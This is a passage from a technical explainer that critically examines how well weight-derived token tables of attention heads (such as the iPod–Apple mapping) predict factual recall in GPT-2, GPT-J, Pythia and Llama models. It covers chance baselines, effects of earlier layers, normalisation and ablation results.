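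The association between "van" and Amsterdam is weaker still. "Van" is common in Dutch surnames, so Amsterdam is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known about a person. The mapping is a statistical association with part of a name. It happens to give the right answer for van Limborch, but it also applies to Ludwig van Beethoven, who was born in Bonn.

These examples also fit poorly with the attention-blocking results, which show that the last position gets most of its information from the subject's last token. "iPod" is not the last token of "iPod Classic", and "van" is not the last token of "Philippus van Limborch". A head that reads the vector at "Classic" doesn't start from the embedding of "iPod". The mapping can still matter if earlier attention layers have copied enough information about "iPod" to that position, or if the head also attends to "iPod" itself, but the lookup doesn't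 test for either.

Name associations may account for many of the correct answers. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,209 CounterFact queries that this GPT-2 answers correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably rely on shallow cues. They also found about 365 queries on subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact.

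Saynova and colleagues describe the tests in the 2024 version of their paper. To see whether the prompt alone suggested the answer, they replaced the subject with a generic word, as in "It is the capital city of". For queries about people, they also asked the model in which country or city the name is common. They flagged a query if the original answer was among the model's top ten tokens in either test. Of the 510 flagged queries, 335 were flagged only by the prompt test, 155 only by the name test, and 20 by both.

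Only 205 of the queries were suitable for the name test, and 175 of these (85%) failed it. The paper reports 92.5%, which doesn't match its own counts. The test is lenient because an answer in the top ten shows that a cue was available, not that the model used it. Still, only about 478 queries were both free of detected cues and about well-known subjects.

Saynova and colleagues also tried prompts about invented people. GPT-2 completed "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" with "Ukraine", and it associated Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy. A row for a name fragment could produce answers like these even though the model has no facts about the person. In the 2025 version, late MLP layers at the last position seem critical for guesses and shallow cues, whereas the results for well-memorised facts point to middle-layer MLPs. An average over CounterFact therefore mixes queries that the model may process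 in different ways.

### The "knowledge hub" heads

Seven heads in GPT-2 extracted the attribute for at least 10% of the queries each. Geva and colleagues searched the full tables of these heads for the highest-scoring pairs, and call the heads "knowledge hubs" because the top pairs include hundreds of factual associations across various relations. They print examples from three of the seven:

| Head (layer, number) | Some of its top pairs |
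|---|---|
| (43, 25) | Finland and Finnish, Blackhawks and Chicago, Auckland and NZ, Saskatchewan and Alberta |
| (36, 20) | Koreans and Seoul, Norwegian and Oslo, Israel and Hebrew, Vietnamese and Thai |
| (31, 9) | oglu and Turkish, Hiro and Japanese, Sven and Swedish, Sven and Danish |

These lists are much more coherent than one would expect from arbitrary matrices. All three heads deal with places, nationalities and languages, which are common answers in the dataset, so it makes sense that such heads would be useful for many queries.

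The pairs are not a list of facts. Saskatchewan is paired with Alberta, a neighbouring province, and Vietnamese with Thai, a different nationality. Head (31, 9) pairs "Sven" with Swedish, Norwegian and Danish, although most people called Sven have only one of these nationalities. Head (36, 20) pairs some tokens with a capital and others with a language. Nothing in the pair identifies the relation, so other parts of the model have to select the right kind of answer.

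The paper defines extraction events for whole layers and doesn't explain how it attributed an extraction to a single head, so the number seven is hard to reproduce from the text alone.

### How many matches would chance produce?

A match rate of 30% means little without knowing how often the lookup would succeed by accident. Suppose that every row of every table is a random ordering of 50,000 tokens. The probability that the attribute is in the top ten of one row is then 10/50,000, or 0.02%. If the search covers H heads and the subject has m tokens, the probability of at least one match is

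1 − (1 − 10/50,000)^(H × m)

The result depends heavily on how many heads the search covers. GPT-2 has 1,200 heads (25 per layer), and GPT-J has 448 (16 per layer).

| Heads searched | One subject token | Three subject tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one layer | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2, all layers | 21% | 51% |
| GPT-J, one layer | 0.3% | 1% |
| GPT-J, all layers | 9% | 24% |

If the search covered only the layer where the extraction event occurred, GPT-2's 30.2% is at least 20 times chance for subjects of up to three tokens. If it covered all layers, 30.2% is not much above chance for one-token subjects and well below it for three-token subjects. GPT-J's 39.3% is above chance for both one-token and three-token subjects, whichever layers the search covered.

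The paper doesn't specify which heads the search covered. It uses ℓ for both the layer of an event and the layer of the head's table, which suggests a search within one layer. The released code doesn't answer this either. According to its README, the notebook contains the attention-blocking, extraction and enrichment experiments. For the analysis of head weights, Geva and colleagues refer readers to the code of Dar and colleagues.

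The number of matching heads also better fits a search within the extracting layer than one across all 1,200 heads. About 825 of the GPT-2 queries had an extraction event. If the search had covered all heads and the rows were random, chance matches alone would have involved about 180 heads for one-token subjects and about 470 for three-token subjects, spread evenly over the layers. The paper reports 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. If the search was within the extracting layer, the 30.2% is far above this simple estimate of chance. This evidence isn't decisive, because real rows are not random.

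The random-ordering estimate is also too low for real rows, because many CounterFact answers are countries, cities and languages, and some heads promote such words for a wide range of tokens. If a head had "French" in the top ten of almost every row for a name fragment, it would match almost every person whose answer is "French", without containing anything specific about them. Saynova and colleagues left some relations out of their dataset because a few answers dominated them, so this is a realistic concern.

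A better baseline would keep the real subjects, answers and tables but shuffle the pairs. It would replace each event's attribute with the answer to another query about the same relation, such as another person's native language, and repeat the lookup. If the match rate stayed near 30%, that would mean the heads only promote typical answers for that relation. If it fell to a few percent, that would mean the tables link particular subject tokens to particular answers. Geva and colleagues report no such baseline, so their figures are consistent with either explanation.

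### What the match rates support

The lookup shows that the weights of some head often contain a readable association between part of the subject and the answer. Random orderings can't explain how often this happens if the search was limited to the extracting layer. Examples such as iPod and Apple also make it likely that some matches are specific to the subject. The result was surprising when it appeared because researchers had mostly looked for factual knowledge in the MLPs.

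A match doesn't show that the head caused the extraction event. The layer's output is the sum of what all its heads write, and the lookup doesn't check whether the matching head attended to the subject or what it wrote on that query. The percentages also count events rather than facts, so a query with extraction events in four layers counts four times.

Most events had no match (69.8% in GPT-2 and 60.7% in GPT-J), even though the right answer ranked first in the attention output. Some of the missing mappings may be just outside the top ten, and in other cases several heads may each raise the answer a little. The heads may also respond to attributes that earlier layers added to the subject's vector, which a table of raw embeddings doesn't include. Geva and colleagues have some evidence for this, since giving the attention layers an early version of the subject's vectors lowered the extraction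 rate by up to half.

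## Why does the table only approximate what the head does in context?

The token table is exact for the one-layer models without MLPs that Elhage and colleagues studied, as long as one ignores biases and layer normalisation. These models also keep position out of the residual stream, because they use position vectors only to compute queries and keys. Nothing has changed a token's vector by the time a head reads it, so the vector at position i is simply the token's embedding, e_i. The logits at the last position, N, are

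e_N U + Σ_h Σ_i A_Ni e_i W_VO U

where h runs over the heads, each with its own attention weights A_Ni and its own W_VO. The product e_i W_VO U is the row of the head's token table for the token at position i. If the entry for iPod and Apple is 2 and the head gives 0.7 of its attention to "iPod", it adds exactly 1.4 to the logit of "Apple". The other part, e_N U, depends only on the current token and bypasses the heads.

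### A second attention layer

A head in a second layer reads the embedding plus whatever the first layer has written at the same position. Suppose head g in the first layer copies information from position j to position i, and head h in the second layer then attends to position i. Apart from the attention weights, head h now adds two things to the logits:

e_i W_VO(h) U + e_j W_VO(g) W_VO(h) U

The table for head h contains only the part that starts from e_i. Elhage and colleagues call the combination of g and h a virtual attention head, because it moves information from j to the last position with its own value-output matrix, which is the product of the value-output matrices of g and h.

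"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measured how much virtual heads matter in a small two-layer model without MLPs. It froze the attention weights and ran the model several times, controlling what each head could read. One run gives the logits that the model would produce if every head read only raw embeddings, as the token tables assume. Letting the second-layer heads also process the first layer's output made little further difference to the model's prediction error. In this model, the tables combined with the true attention weights therefore predict text almost as well as the full network does.

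Elhage and colleagues warn that virtual heads may be much more important in larger models, partly because there are so many of them. A head in the 37th layer of the largest GPT-2 has 900 heads in the layers before it, and each could pass information to it.

### MLPs and the full sum

Real models also have MLPs. Leaving normalisation aside for now, the vector that a head reads at position i is

x_i = e_i + p_i + a_i + m_i

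where

- e_i is the embedding of the token;
- p_i is the position vector, in models such as GPT-2 that have one;
- a_i is the sum of everything that earlier attention layers have written at position i;
- m_i is the sum of everything that earlier MLPs have written there.

Because the head is linear, its effect on the logits splits in the same way:

x_i W_VO U = e_i W_VO U + p_i W_VO U + a_i W_VO U + m_i W_VO U

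The token table gives only e_i W_VO U, the head's response to the token embedding. For a head in the 37th layer of GPT-2, x_i is the sum of 74 vectors (the embedding, the position vector, 36 attention outputs and 36 MLP outputs). The position vector is the same for every token at a given position, so it can't distinguish one subject from another. The attention and MLP outputs depend on the text up to position i, so they can't be calculated from a list of token embeddings alone.

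The toy head shows what this can do to a reading. Suppose that earlier layers recognise the Walkman as a Sony product and add (0, 0, 0, 2) to its embedding, so the head reads (0, 1, 0, 2). Suppose also that another text wrongly claims that Sony makes the iPod, and earlier layers respond by adding (0, 0, −1, 1) to the embedding of iPod, so the head reads (1, 0, −1, 1). Multiplying these vectors by W_VO and U gives:

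| Token | Apple, from the table | Apple, in context | Sony, from the table | Sony, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkman | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| iPod | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

In the Walkman example, the table entry explains only 0.5 of the 6.5 that the head adds to "Sony", so someone looking for strong mappings would probably have missed this one. In the iPod example, the table suggests that the head promotes "Apple", but in context it lowers "Apple" and raises "Sony". Both examples use the same weights. The two 3s in the matrix, which don't affect the table, account for the entire difference between the table and what the head does in context.

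### Tokens, sizes and causes

A table may be accurate about only some of three things: which tokens rank highest, how large the effect is, and what causes the head's output. The toy table gets the ranking wrong for the iPod. For the Walkman, it ranks the right company first, but the effect it gives is 13 times too small. It also misleads about the cause, because most of the head's output responds to information that earlier layers added, not to the token "Walkman".

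The cause is easier to see if the toy model has tied embeddings, so that Sony's embedding is (0, 0, 0, 1). The vector (0, 1, 0, 2) is then the embedding of Walkman plus twice the embedding of Sony. The head's response is the Walkman row plus twice the Sony row, which gives 0.5 + 2 × 3 = 6.5 for "Sony". Most of this, 6 out of 6.5, comes from the head copying a company name already in the vector.

Dar and colleagues use a similar picture to justify their tables. They treat a vector in the residual stream as a sum of updates, each corresponding to a concept, by which they mean roughly a list of related tokens. If this is right, the table contains the head's response to enriched vectors, but spread over the rows of other tokens, so a search limited to the subject's own row would not find it.

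But some of what earlier layers write may not resemble any token's embedding. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models, the embeddings and unembeddings lie mostly within a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. Layers can use the remaining dimensions to pass information to one another. Head weights that read from these dimensions have almost no effect on the head's token table, even if they matter a lot when the model runs.

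### How much do the earlier layers contribute?

One piece of evidence from the 2023 factual-recall study is the attributes rate, the share of a vector's top tokens that relate to the subject. The rate was close to 50% in the upper layers and far lower for the average of the subject's token embeddings. When Geva and colleagues measured each of the subject's tokens separately and kept the highest rate, they got 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. These figures are still far below 50%, though they are a fairer comparison for the study's lookup in the token tables, which also accepted a match from any of the subject's tokens.

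The attributes rate is indirect evidence, because it measures the raw vector before a head applies its weights. In the toy model, the head maps iPod to Apple even though the embedding of iPod has a dot product of zero with the unembedding of Apple. Projection to the vocabulary is also less reliable in early layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

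The subject's vector also keeps changing across layers 24 to 45, which contain most of the mappings found. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens after layer 25 of GPT-2 include "Jr", "Sr" and "era", which would suit almost any man's name. After layer 35 they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". So two heads ten layers apart can read quite different vectors for the same subject, even though their tables are built from the same embeddings.

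The other evidence comes from an intervention in which Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's vectors that later attention layers in GPT-2 read with its vectors from an early stage (the raw embeddings, or the output of layer 1, 5, 10 or 20). The extraction rate (the share of queries with at least one extraction event) fell by up to 50%, so attention layers write the answer less often when they read a less enriched subject. This doesn't isolate the effect of the value-output matrices, because a head also computes its keys from the vectors it reads. Some heads may have failed to write the answer because they no longer attended to the subject.

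Much of the difference came from the first layer, whichever positions Geva and colleagues replaced. The extraction rate was 5% with raw embeddings at the non-subject positions and 59% with vectors from after layer 1. Raw embeddings are therefore an especially poor substitute for what later heads read. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, mention a variant of the table in which the embeddings first pass through the model's first MLP.

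A gradient-based analysis also suggests that enrichment continues through many layers. Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at each position by the gradient of the predicted token's logit to roughly estimate how much that position contributes at a given layer. On average, the subject's tokens remained relevant until about two-thirds of the way through the network, while the words expressing the relation were relevant mainly in the first few layers.

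### Is a changed vector always a problem?

Context changes some words' vectors more than others. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed 800 words in the same 128 sentence templates and used cosine similarity to compare each word's vectors across the sentences. They also estimated how much information each word carries by itself from how far it shifts a model's answers to 150 queries. Words that carry little information varied more from sentence to sentence. Words with a more specific meaning, such as the names of famous people, carried more information and tended to be more stable. Some templates don't suit every word, so they repeated the comparison using only the grammatical sentences.

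This is mildly encouraging for factual recall, where the subjects are mostly specific names. But a vector that is stable across sentences may still be far from the embedding. If early MLPs add the same attributes to "Newton" in every sentence, the resulting vectors will resemble one another but not the embedding. The comparison by Cho and colleagues doesn't measure this distance from the embedding.

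Even the distance from the embedding would be a poor guide to the error of a particular table. A head with a width of 64 responds to at most 64 independent directions of its input, and the others have no effect on its output. In the toy model, the vector (1, 6, 0, −1) is almost perpendicular to the embedding of iPod, with a cosine similarity of 0.16, and about six times as long. Yet the head gives it exactly the scores in the table, 2 for "Apple" and 0 for "Sony", because the head's responses to the two added components cancel. The vector (1, 0, −0.7, 0) is much closer to the embedding, with a similarity of 0.82, but its score for "Apple" falls from 2 to −0.1. The error depends on the size of the change after multiplication by W_VO U, which differs from head to head.

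### Subjects of several tokens

When a name has several tokens, the embedding of the last one may have little to do with the subject. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the top tokens at the end of the name after layer 22 of GPT-J include "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". "Montana" is also a US state, so its row in a geographical head's table probably contains mostly places. The model has to combine "Montana" with "Joe" to arrive at "quarterback".

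Earlier attention layers can bring information about "Joe" to the position of "Montana", where MLPs can process the two together. Because MLPs are not linear, adding the table rows for "Joe" and "Montana" may not produce anything about football.

The same problem affects "iPod Classic", where the mapping to Apple is in the "iPod" row but the last position reads mainly from "Classic". A later head h can find information about "iPod" there if an earlier head g has copied it, but the relevant product is then

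e_iPod W_VO(g) W_VO(h) U

This resembles the iPod row of head h's table only if g passes on the embedding mostly unchanged, at least in the directions that h reads. If g or an MLP changes the embedding into another form, the iPod row of h describes a computation that doesn't take place at "Classic". In practice, Elhelo and Geva found that scores based on one-token subjects usually agreed with the heads' outputs about as well for longer subjects as for one-token ones.

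### Normalisation

The division by σ remains after normalisation is folded into the weights, and σ depends on the whole vector, including everything that earlier layers have added. The embedding's contribution therefore shrinks as the vector grows, even if no layer removes any of it.

The toy head can illustrate this if we normalise each vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, without subtracting the mean. The root mean square is 0.5 for the raw embedding of Walkman, so the table entry of 0.5 becomes 1. For the enriched vector, it is about 1.12. The head now adds 5.8 to "Sony", and only 0.45 of this comes from the embedding. A table computed from normalised embeddings would therefore show the embedding's contribution as more than twice its actual size.

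When the head attends to two positions, the division by σ also affects how much each counts relative to the other. Elhage and colleagues treat normalisation as a variable weight on every path that runs through it, and note that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 models, the entries of the vector at the first position of a text consistently have a higher variance than those at other positions. If a query begins with a one-token subject, the subject's embedding is therefore probably an unusually small part of the input to later heads.

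The model also normalises the final vector before computing the logits. Direct logit attribution usually treats the final σ as a constant, but removing a head's output changes σ and so rescales what all the other components have written. Let r be the final vector, c the head's output, and σ and σ′ the standard deviations with and without the head. With centring and γ folded in, the formulas that Baroni and colleagues use imply that

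exact direct effect − direct logit attribution = (1/σ − 1/σ′)(r − c) U

They measured this difference for every head of the smallest GPT-2 on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. On average, the difference was 49% as large as the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30–66%). It disappeared when they replaced each σ in the model with a constant and trained the model further to adapt it.

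This error adds to any error in the token table, since it arises even when a researcher uses the head's actual output. The 49% may overstate the effect on the model's predictions because it concerns individual logits. Shifting every token's logit by the same amount counts as an error here but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Biases

Many models add a constant vector, called a bias, when they compute the values, and another when they compute the attention output. The table leaves out both. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its value bias b_V contributes b_V W_O to the output whatever the head attends to. The output bias is also constant and belongs to the whole layer. Folding the normalisation into the weights produces one more constant, β W_VO.

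These constants can change which token comes first. If the toy head had a bias that always added 3 to "Sony", then "Sony" would outscore "Apple" 3 to 2 even for the raw embedding of iPod. The difference between two subjects' scores would stay the same, so "Apple" would still score higher for iPod than for Walkman. Biases are therefore a more serious problem for a list of top tokens than for a comparison between rows. Elhelo and Geva also omit them and acknowledge that they may influence the heads' outputs.

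### Where the head looks

Each row of the table describes what the head outputs when it gives all its attention to one token. In practice, a head usually divides its attention among several positions, and the top token of its output may come from a position other than the subject.

Results from Geva and colleagues suggest that extraction usually involves more than one position. When they let the last position attend only to the subject's last token, the share of queries with an extraction event fell from 68.2% to 23.5% in GPT-2 and from 76.7% to 31.3% in GPT-J. When they also let the last position attend to itself, the share was 44.4% in GPT-2 and 34.8% in GPT-J. When they instead blocked only the subject's last token, 37.7% of GPT-2's queries still had an extraction event.

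These interventions are rather drastic, so the numbers don't measure how attention is normally divided. Blocking the first position of a text does damage by itself. A head that can attend to only one position also has to give it a weight of 1, so even heads that normally ignore the subject write their full response to it.

Conversely, the table can show a mapping that the head never uses. The table is computed without W_Q and W_K, which determine where the head attends. An entry of 200 for iPod and Apple therefore has almost no effect on the answer if the head gives "iPod" almost no attention when the question is about its maker. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the first token if they don't find one. The first token's value vector tends to be small, so the head then adds very little. The head's table is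 the same whether or not it finds an earlier occurrence. Elhelo and Geva say that their method doesn't examine the query and key weights.

### What happens after the head has written

Later layers can cancel a head's output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons write almost the opposite of the direction they read, and some heads attend mainly to the current token and write back a negative version of what they read there. An early head could raise "Apple", and such a component could cancel the increase before the last layer. Later layers can also use the head's output as input, which may affect the answer more than the head's direct contribution to the logits.

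Both possibilities are a bigger concern for early heads than for late ones. A head in one of the last layers has few components after it, and Dar and colleagues cite earlier findings that the last layers often barely change the residual stream.

An early head's output may not correspond to tokens at all. A head could, for example, mark a position as the second part of a name, so that later MLPs combine it with the first part. The table would still list ten top tokens in every row, but none would describe the head's function. Elhelo and Geva expect their method to miss such positional features, as well as idioms, whose meaning doesn't belong to any single token. They also found readable patterns in a smaller share of heads in the early layers than in the middle and upper ones, and suggest that early layers compute general-purpose features for later layers to use.

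## How well does the table predict what heads do across relations and models?

How much these errors matter in practice depends on how often they occur, which we can't tell from a few examples. In work first released in December 2024 and revised in 2025, Elhelo and Geva tested token tables on 20 relations and six models. They call the method MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS).

The models are GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2), Pythia 6.9B and 12B, Microsoft's Phi-2, and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. Five of the relations are factual, such as country to capital and product to company. Five are algorithmic, such as copying a word or giving its first letter. Eight are linguistic, such as verb to past tense, and two are translations from English.

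For each relation, Elhelo and Geva collected known pairs from Wikidata, published datasets and ChatGPT. They kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens, and dropped a relation from a model if 30 or fewer pairs remained. This left 32 to 45 pairs of countries and capitals, depending on the vocabulary. In every model except Llama-3.1 70B, they also passed the embeddings through the first MLP before computing the tables, so most of their scores don't come from the plain table E W_VO U.

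### The relation score

The relation score of a head is the share of known pairs (s, t) for which the target t is among the k highest-scoring tokens in row s:

score = (number of pairs with t in the top k of row s) / (number of pairs)

Suppose that a head's table ranks the correct makers of five products as follows (the ranks are invented):

| Product read | Correct maker | Maker's rank in the product's row | In the top 10? |
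|---|---|---|---|
| iPod | Apple | 5 | yes |
| Xbox | Microsoft | 2 | yes |
| Walkman | Sony | 8 | yes |
| Bravia | Sony | 31 | no |
| Mustang | Ford | 240 | no |

With k = 10, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. With k = 1, it would be zero, because no maker ranks first. The score doesn't depend on how large the entries are or which other tokens are in the top ten. A second version uses the lowest-scoring tokens in each row to find heads that suppress the target.

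Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 for most relations in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and Pythia, and to 25 in Llama-3.1, whose larger vocabulary contains more versions of each word. Both values are about 0.02% of the model's vocabulary. They used stricter values, 1 and 3, for the two copying relations.

A head counts as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. In GPT-2 XL, seven of the 43 country-capital pairs are enough to meet this threshold, so a "country-to-capital head" may fail to map most of the countries to their capitals.

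They chose this threshold partly by comparing heads with random matrices. A head might seem to implement a relation only because related tokens have similar embeddings. To check this, they replaced each layer's W_VO matrices with the same number of random ones, drawn from a normal distribution with that layer's average mean and standard deviation. In five of the models, no random matrix passed the threshold for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

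If the rows of a random matrix's table were independent random orderings, almost none would pass. The five that did suggest that the arrangement of GPT-2 XL's embeddings can occasionally produce a pattern alone, but this accounts for very few of the 250. The control shows that training put most of these patterns into the weights, but it does not show that each head distinguishes one subject from another.

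### How many heads pass

The number of heads that pass varies a lot between models. The highest scores are for the best head in each model, and a dash means that there is no published figure:

| Model | Heads in total | Country-to-capital heads | Highest score | Product-to-company heads | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 60 | 0.98 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Phi-2 | 1,024 | 17 | – | 4 | – |
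| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 26 | 0.97 | – | – |
| Pythia 12B | 1,440 | 31 | 0.97 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 5 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 26 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.36 |

In GPT-2 XL, 5% of heads pass the country-to-capital test, compared with about 0.5% in both Llama models. The pairing of iPod with Apple is part of a wider pattern in GPT-2 XL, where one head ranks the right company in the top ten for 26 of 40 products. Some relations barely appear. Only two heads pass the test for pairing homophones, such as "steal" and "steel", and both are in Llama-3.1 70B.

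Elhelo and Geva argue that different models encode relations to similar degrees, because the highest scores for a relation are similar across models. For country to capital, the highest scores are roughly similar in the four models they plot, but about half as large in Llama-3.1 8B, which they don't plot. Scores for other relations differ more. For the first letter of a word, the highest score is 0.32 in GPT-2 XL and 0.95 in Llama-3.1 70B.

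Relations may also differ in how concentrated they are in single heads. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise relations from individual heads' contributions. The range of a relation's possible answers predicted how concentrated its features were in individual heads. This evidence comes from running the models, so it doesn't depend on the token tables.

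Most of the heads that pass are in the middle and upper layers, and many pass for several relations. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of them cover relations from more than one of the four categories, compared with 11% in the Llama models. Depending on the model, 20% to 36% of the classified heads suppress the targets of at least one relation.

Llama-3.1 uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share the same key and value matrices. Heads in a group often have the same relations, or one promotes what another suppresses. This makes sense because heads with the same W_V extract the same information and differ only in what W_O does with it. Counting them separately therefore somewhat overstates how many independent copies of a relation the model has.

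### Could a fixed list of answers pass?

A head can pass without distinguishing one country from another. Suppose a head has the same ten capitals at the top of every row. In GPT-2 XL, it would get ten of the 43 pairs right and score 23%, well above the threshold. In Llama-3.1, where k is 25 and there are 45 pairs, a fixed list of 25 capitals would score 56%, higher than the best country-to-capital head in the 8B model.

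Relations with few possible answers make this even easier. A head that always promotes "he", "she", "it" and "they" would score close to 100% for noun to pronoun. The random matrices don't test for this, because nothing biases them toward pronouns or capitals.

No fixed list of ten tokens could produce the highest scores in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. A score of 0.98 means that 42 of the 43 capitals are in the top ten of the right rows. A fixed list is more plausible for heads just above the threshold. Shuffling the capitals among the countries would test for one, as it would for the 2023 lookup.

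Another analysis by Elhelo and Geva gives a reason to run this test. For each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they took the top token of every row in the table and counted the distinct tokens. The count generally fell from layer to layer, with a slight rise at the end, so heads in the upper layers tend to map the vocabulary to a smaller set of outputs.

### Comparing the tables with what heads write

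To test whether the scores describe real behaviour, Elhelo and Geva ran five of the models, all except Phi-2, on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They took each head's output at "England", multiplied it by U and checked whether "London" was among the top k tokens. The share of pairs that passed was the head's second score. They then measured the correlation between the two scores across all the heads in a model. A correlation of 1 means the two scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

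They did this under two conditions. In one, the head attended to the prompt normally. In the other, which they call "without context", they made the head give all its attention to the subject. Some of the results are:

| Relation | Model | Correlation without context | Correlation with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Pythia 12B | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Country to capital | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
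| Product to company | GPT-2 XL | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Product to company | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Copying | GPT-2 XL | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Word to last letter | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.36 |

In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation without context is at least 0.71 for 16 of the 19 relations tested. Elhelo and Geva note that some of the weak correlations are for relations that no head implements strongly. The best product-to-company head in this model scores only 0.18, so there is little variation to correlate.

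The phrase "without context" is misleading because, as the paper describes it, the restriction applies only to the head under test. In both conditions, all the earlier layers run as usual and add information to the subject's vector before the head reads it. The conditions differ in which positions the head attends to.

The correlations without context are therefore the better evidence on enrichment. They compare tables built from token embeddings with the response to vectors from deep inside the network, and the two agree well for most relations. This is encouraging, because the errors could have made the scores useless. But a phrase like "This is a document about" adds very little information about England, so the test doesn't cover prompts that tell the model something new or false about the subject.

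The correlations drop from the first column to the second, where the head can attend to other tokens too. The difference is small for country to capital in Pythia 12B, but for copying in GPT-2 XL the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.65. A likely explanation is that many copying heads attend to a word only in certain contexts.

One head in the smallest GPT-2 fits this explanation. According to its token table, head 11 in layer 8 copies 88% of the names in the test set. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promoted that name in only 23% of cases. The figure rose to 92% when the prompt began with an example of a name being repeated. The table correctly showed what the head writes when it reads a name, but not when the head reads one.

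Elhelo and Geva compared their scores with earlier research on how the smallest GPT-2 chooses between two names in a sentence. That research had identified three heads that copy names and two that suppress them, and the scores put all five in the right category. However, they missed two of the backup heads, which take over when the main ones are removed. Elhelo and Geva also found 21 more name-copying heads, six of which were known backups. For the other 15, the scores from the tables and from actual outputs had a correlation of 0.94 when the heads attended only to the name. So these heads can probably copy names, whether or not they do so in the sentences used in the earlier research.

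### What the correlations can hide

A high correlation across heads doesn't require the two scores to agree for the heads that matter. Most heads in a model have nothing to do with capitals and may score near zero on both measures, which is agreement of a trivial kind. Take an invented model with 1,000 heads:

- 980 heads score 0 on both measures;
- 10 heads score 0.8 from the table and 0.4 from their outputs;
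- 10 heads score 0.4 from the table and 0.8 from their outputs.

The correlation across all 1,000 heads is 0.80, which would count as strong. Among the 20 heads that do anything, it is −1, because higher table scores go with lower output scores. This case is extreme, but it shows why the correlation among the heads above the threshold is also useful.

The correlation also doesn't compare individual pairs. A head could score 0.5 on both measures if its table had the right capitals for half of the countries and its outputs had the right capitals for the other half. The scores would match even though every prediction from the table was wrong. The published results don't include the share of pairs found in the table that also appear in the head's output, which would be the relevant figure for a question about one fact, such as whether a head maps iPod to Apple.

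A head with a fixed list of capitals would also score similarly on both measures, so a high correlation can't rule this out either. The correlations do support a more general use of the tables, finding the heads in a model that are most likely to promote capitals when given country names.

### Subjects with several tokens

Names with several tokens have no row of their own in the table, so Elhelo and Geva compared the table scores from one-token subjects with the heads' outputs on new pairs with multi-token subjects. They did this for 11 relations in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Pythia 12B.

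There were 64 comparisons, counting the conditions with and without context separately. In 53 of them, the correlation for longer subjects was higher than for one-token subjects or at most about 0.05 lower. The largest drop was 0.13. For country to capital in Pythia 12B, the correlation with context was 0.87 for 30 longer names and 0.85 for one-token names.

The result is better than one might expect, since the last fragment of a country's name may have little to do with the country. Earlier layers might build a representation at that position similar to those of one-token countries. They might also add the capital's name, which the head then copies. Elhelo and Geva found that many name-copying heads in GPT-2 medium also qualify as country-to-capital heads, which is compatible with the copying explanation.

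In either case, the table can be used to find a suitable head without containing the fact itself. It can't show whether a head has the right capital for a country with no row. Where the correlation was weak for one-token subjects, it was usually weak for longer ones too. For copying names in Pythia 12B, the correlation with context was 0.38 for one-token names and 0.33 for longer ones.

### Removing the heads

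A head that writes the right capital may not affect the model's answer. Elhelo and Geva therefore gave the models prompts that require a relation, such as "The capital of Egypt is", and zeroed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads at the last position. They zeroed more heads until accuracy reached zero, no head with a positive score remained, or they had zeroed 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B).

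As one control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen other heads, and averaged the results over five attempts. As another, they removed the relation's heads but tested the model on different relations, to see whether the damage was specific. Accuracy is the share of correct answers:

| Relation and model | Heads removed | Before | After removing the relation's heads | After removing random heads |
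|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital, GPT-2 XL | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Country to capital, Pythia 12B | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital, Llama-3.1 8B | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Country to capital, Llama-3.1 70B | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Country to language, Llama-3.1 70B | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Product to company, GPT-2 XL | 73 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Product to company, Llama-3.1 70B | 59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

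In Pythia 12B, removing 75 of the 1,440 heads left the model unable to name capitals, while its average accuracy on two other relations stayed at about 0.9. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing 19 heads also had a large effect on naming capitals. Researchers can therefore use the token tables to find groups of heads that a model needs for a particular kind of question without first running the model on that question.

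The results for Llama-3.1 70B are much weaker for some relations. The drop from 0.67 to 0.64 for products is one product out of 39, and the drop from 0.96 to 0.90 for languages is about three countries out of 51. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance, even though the random heads caused no drop.

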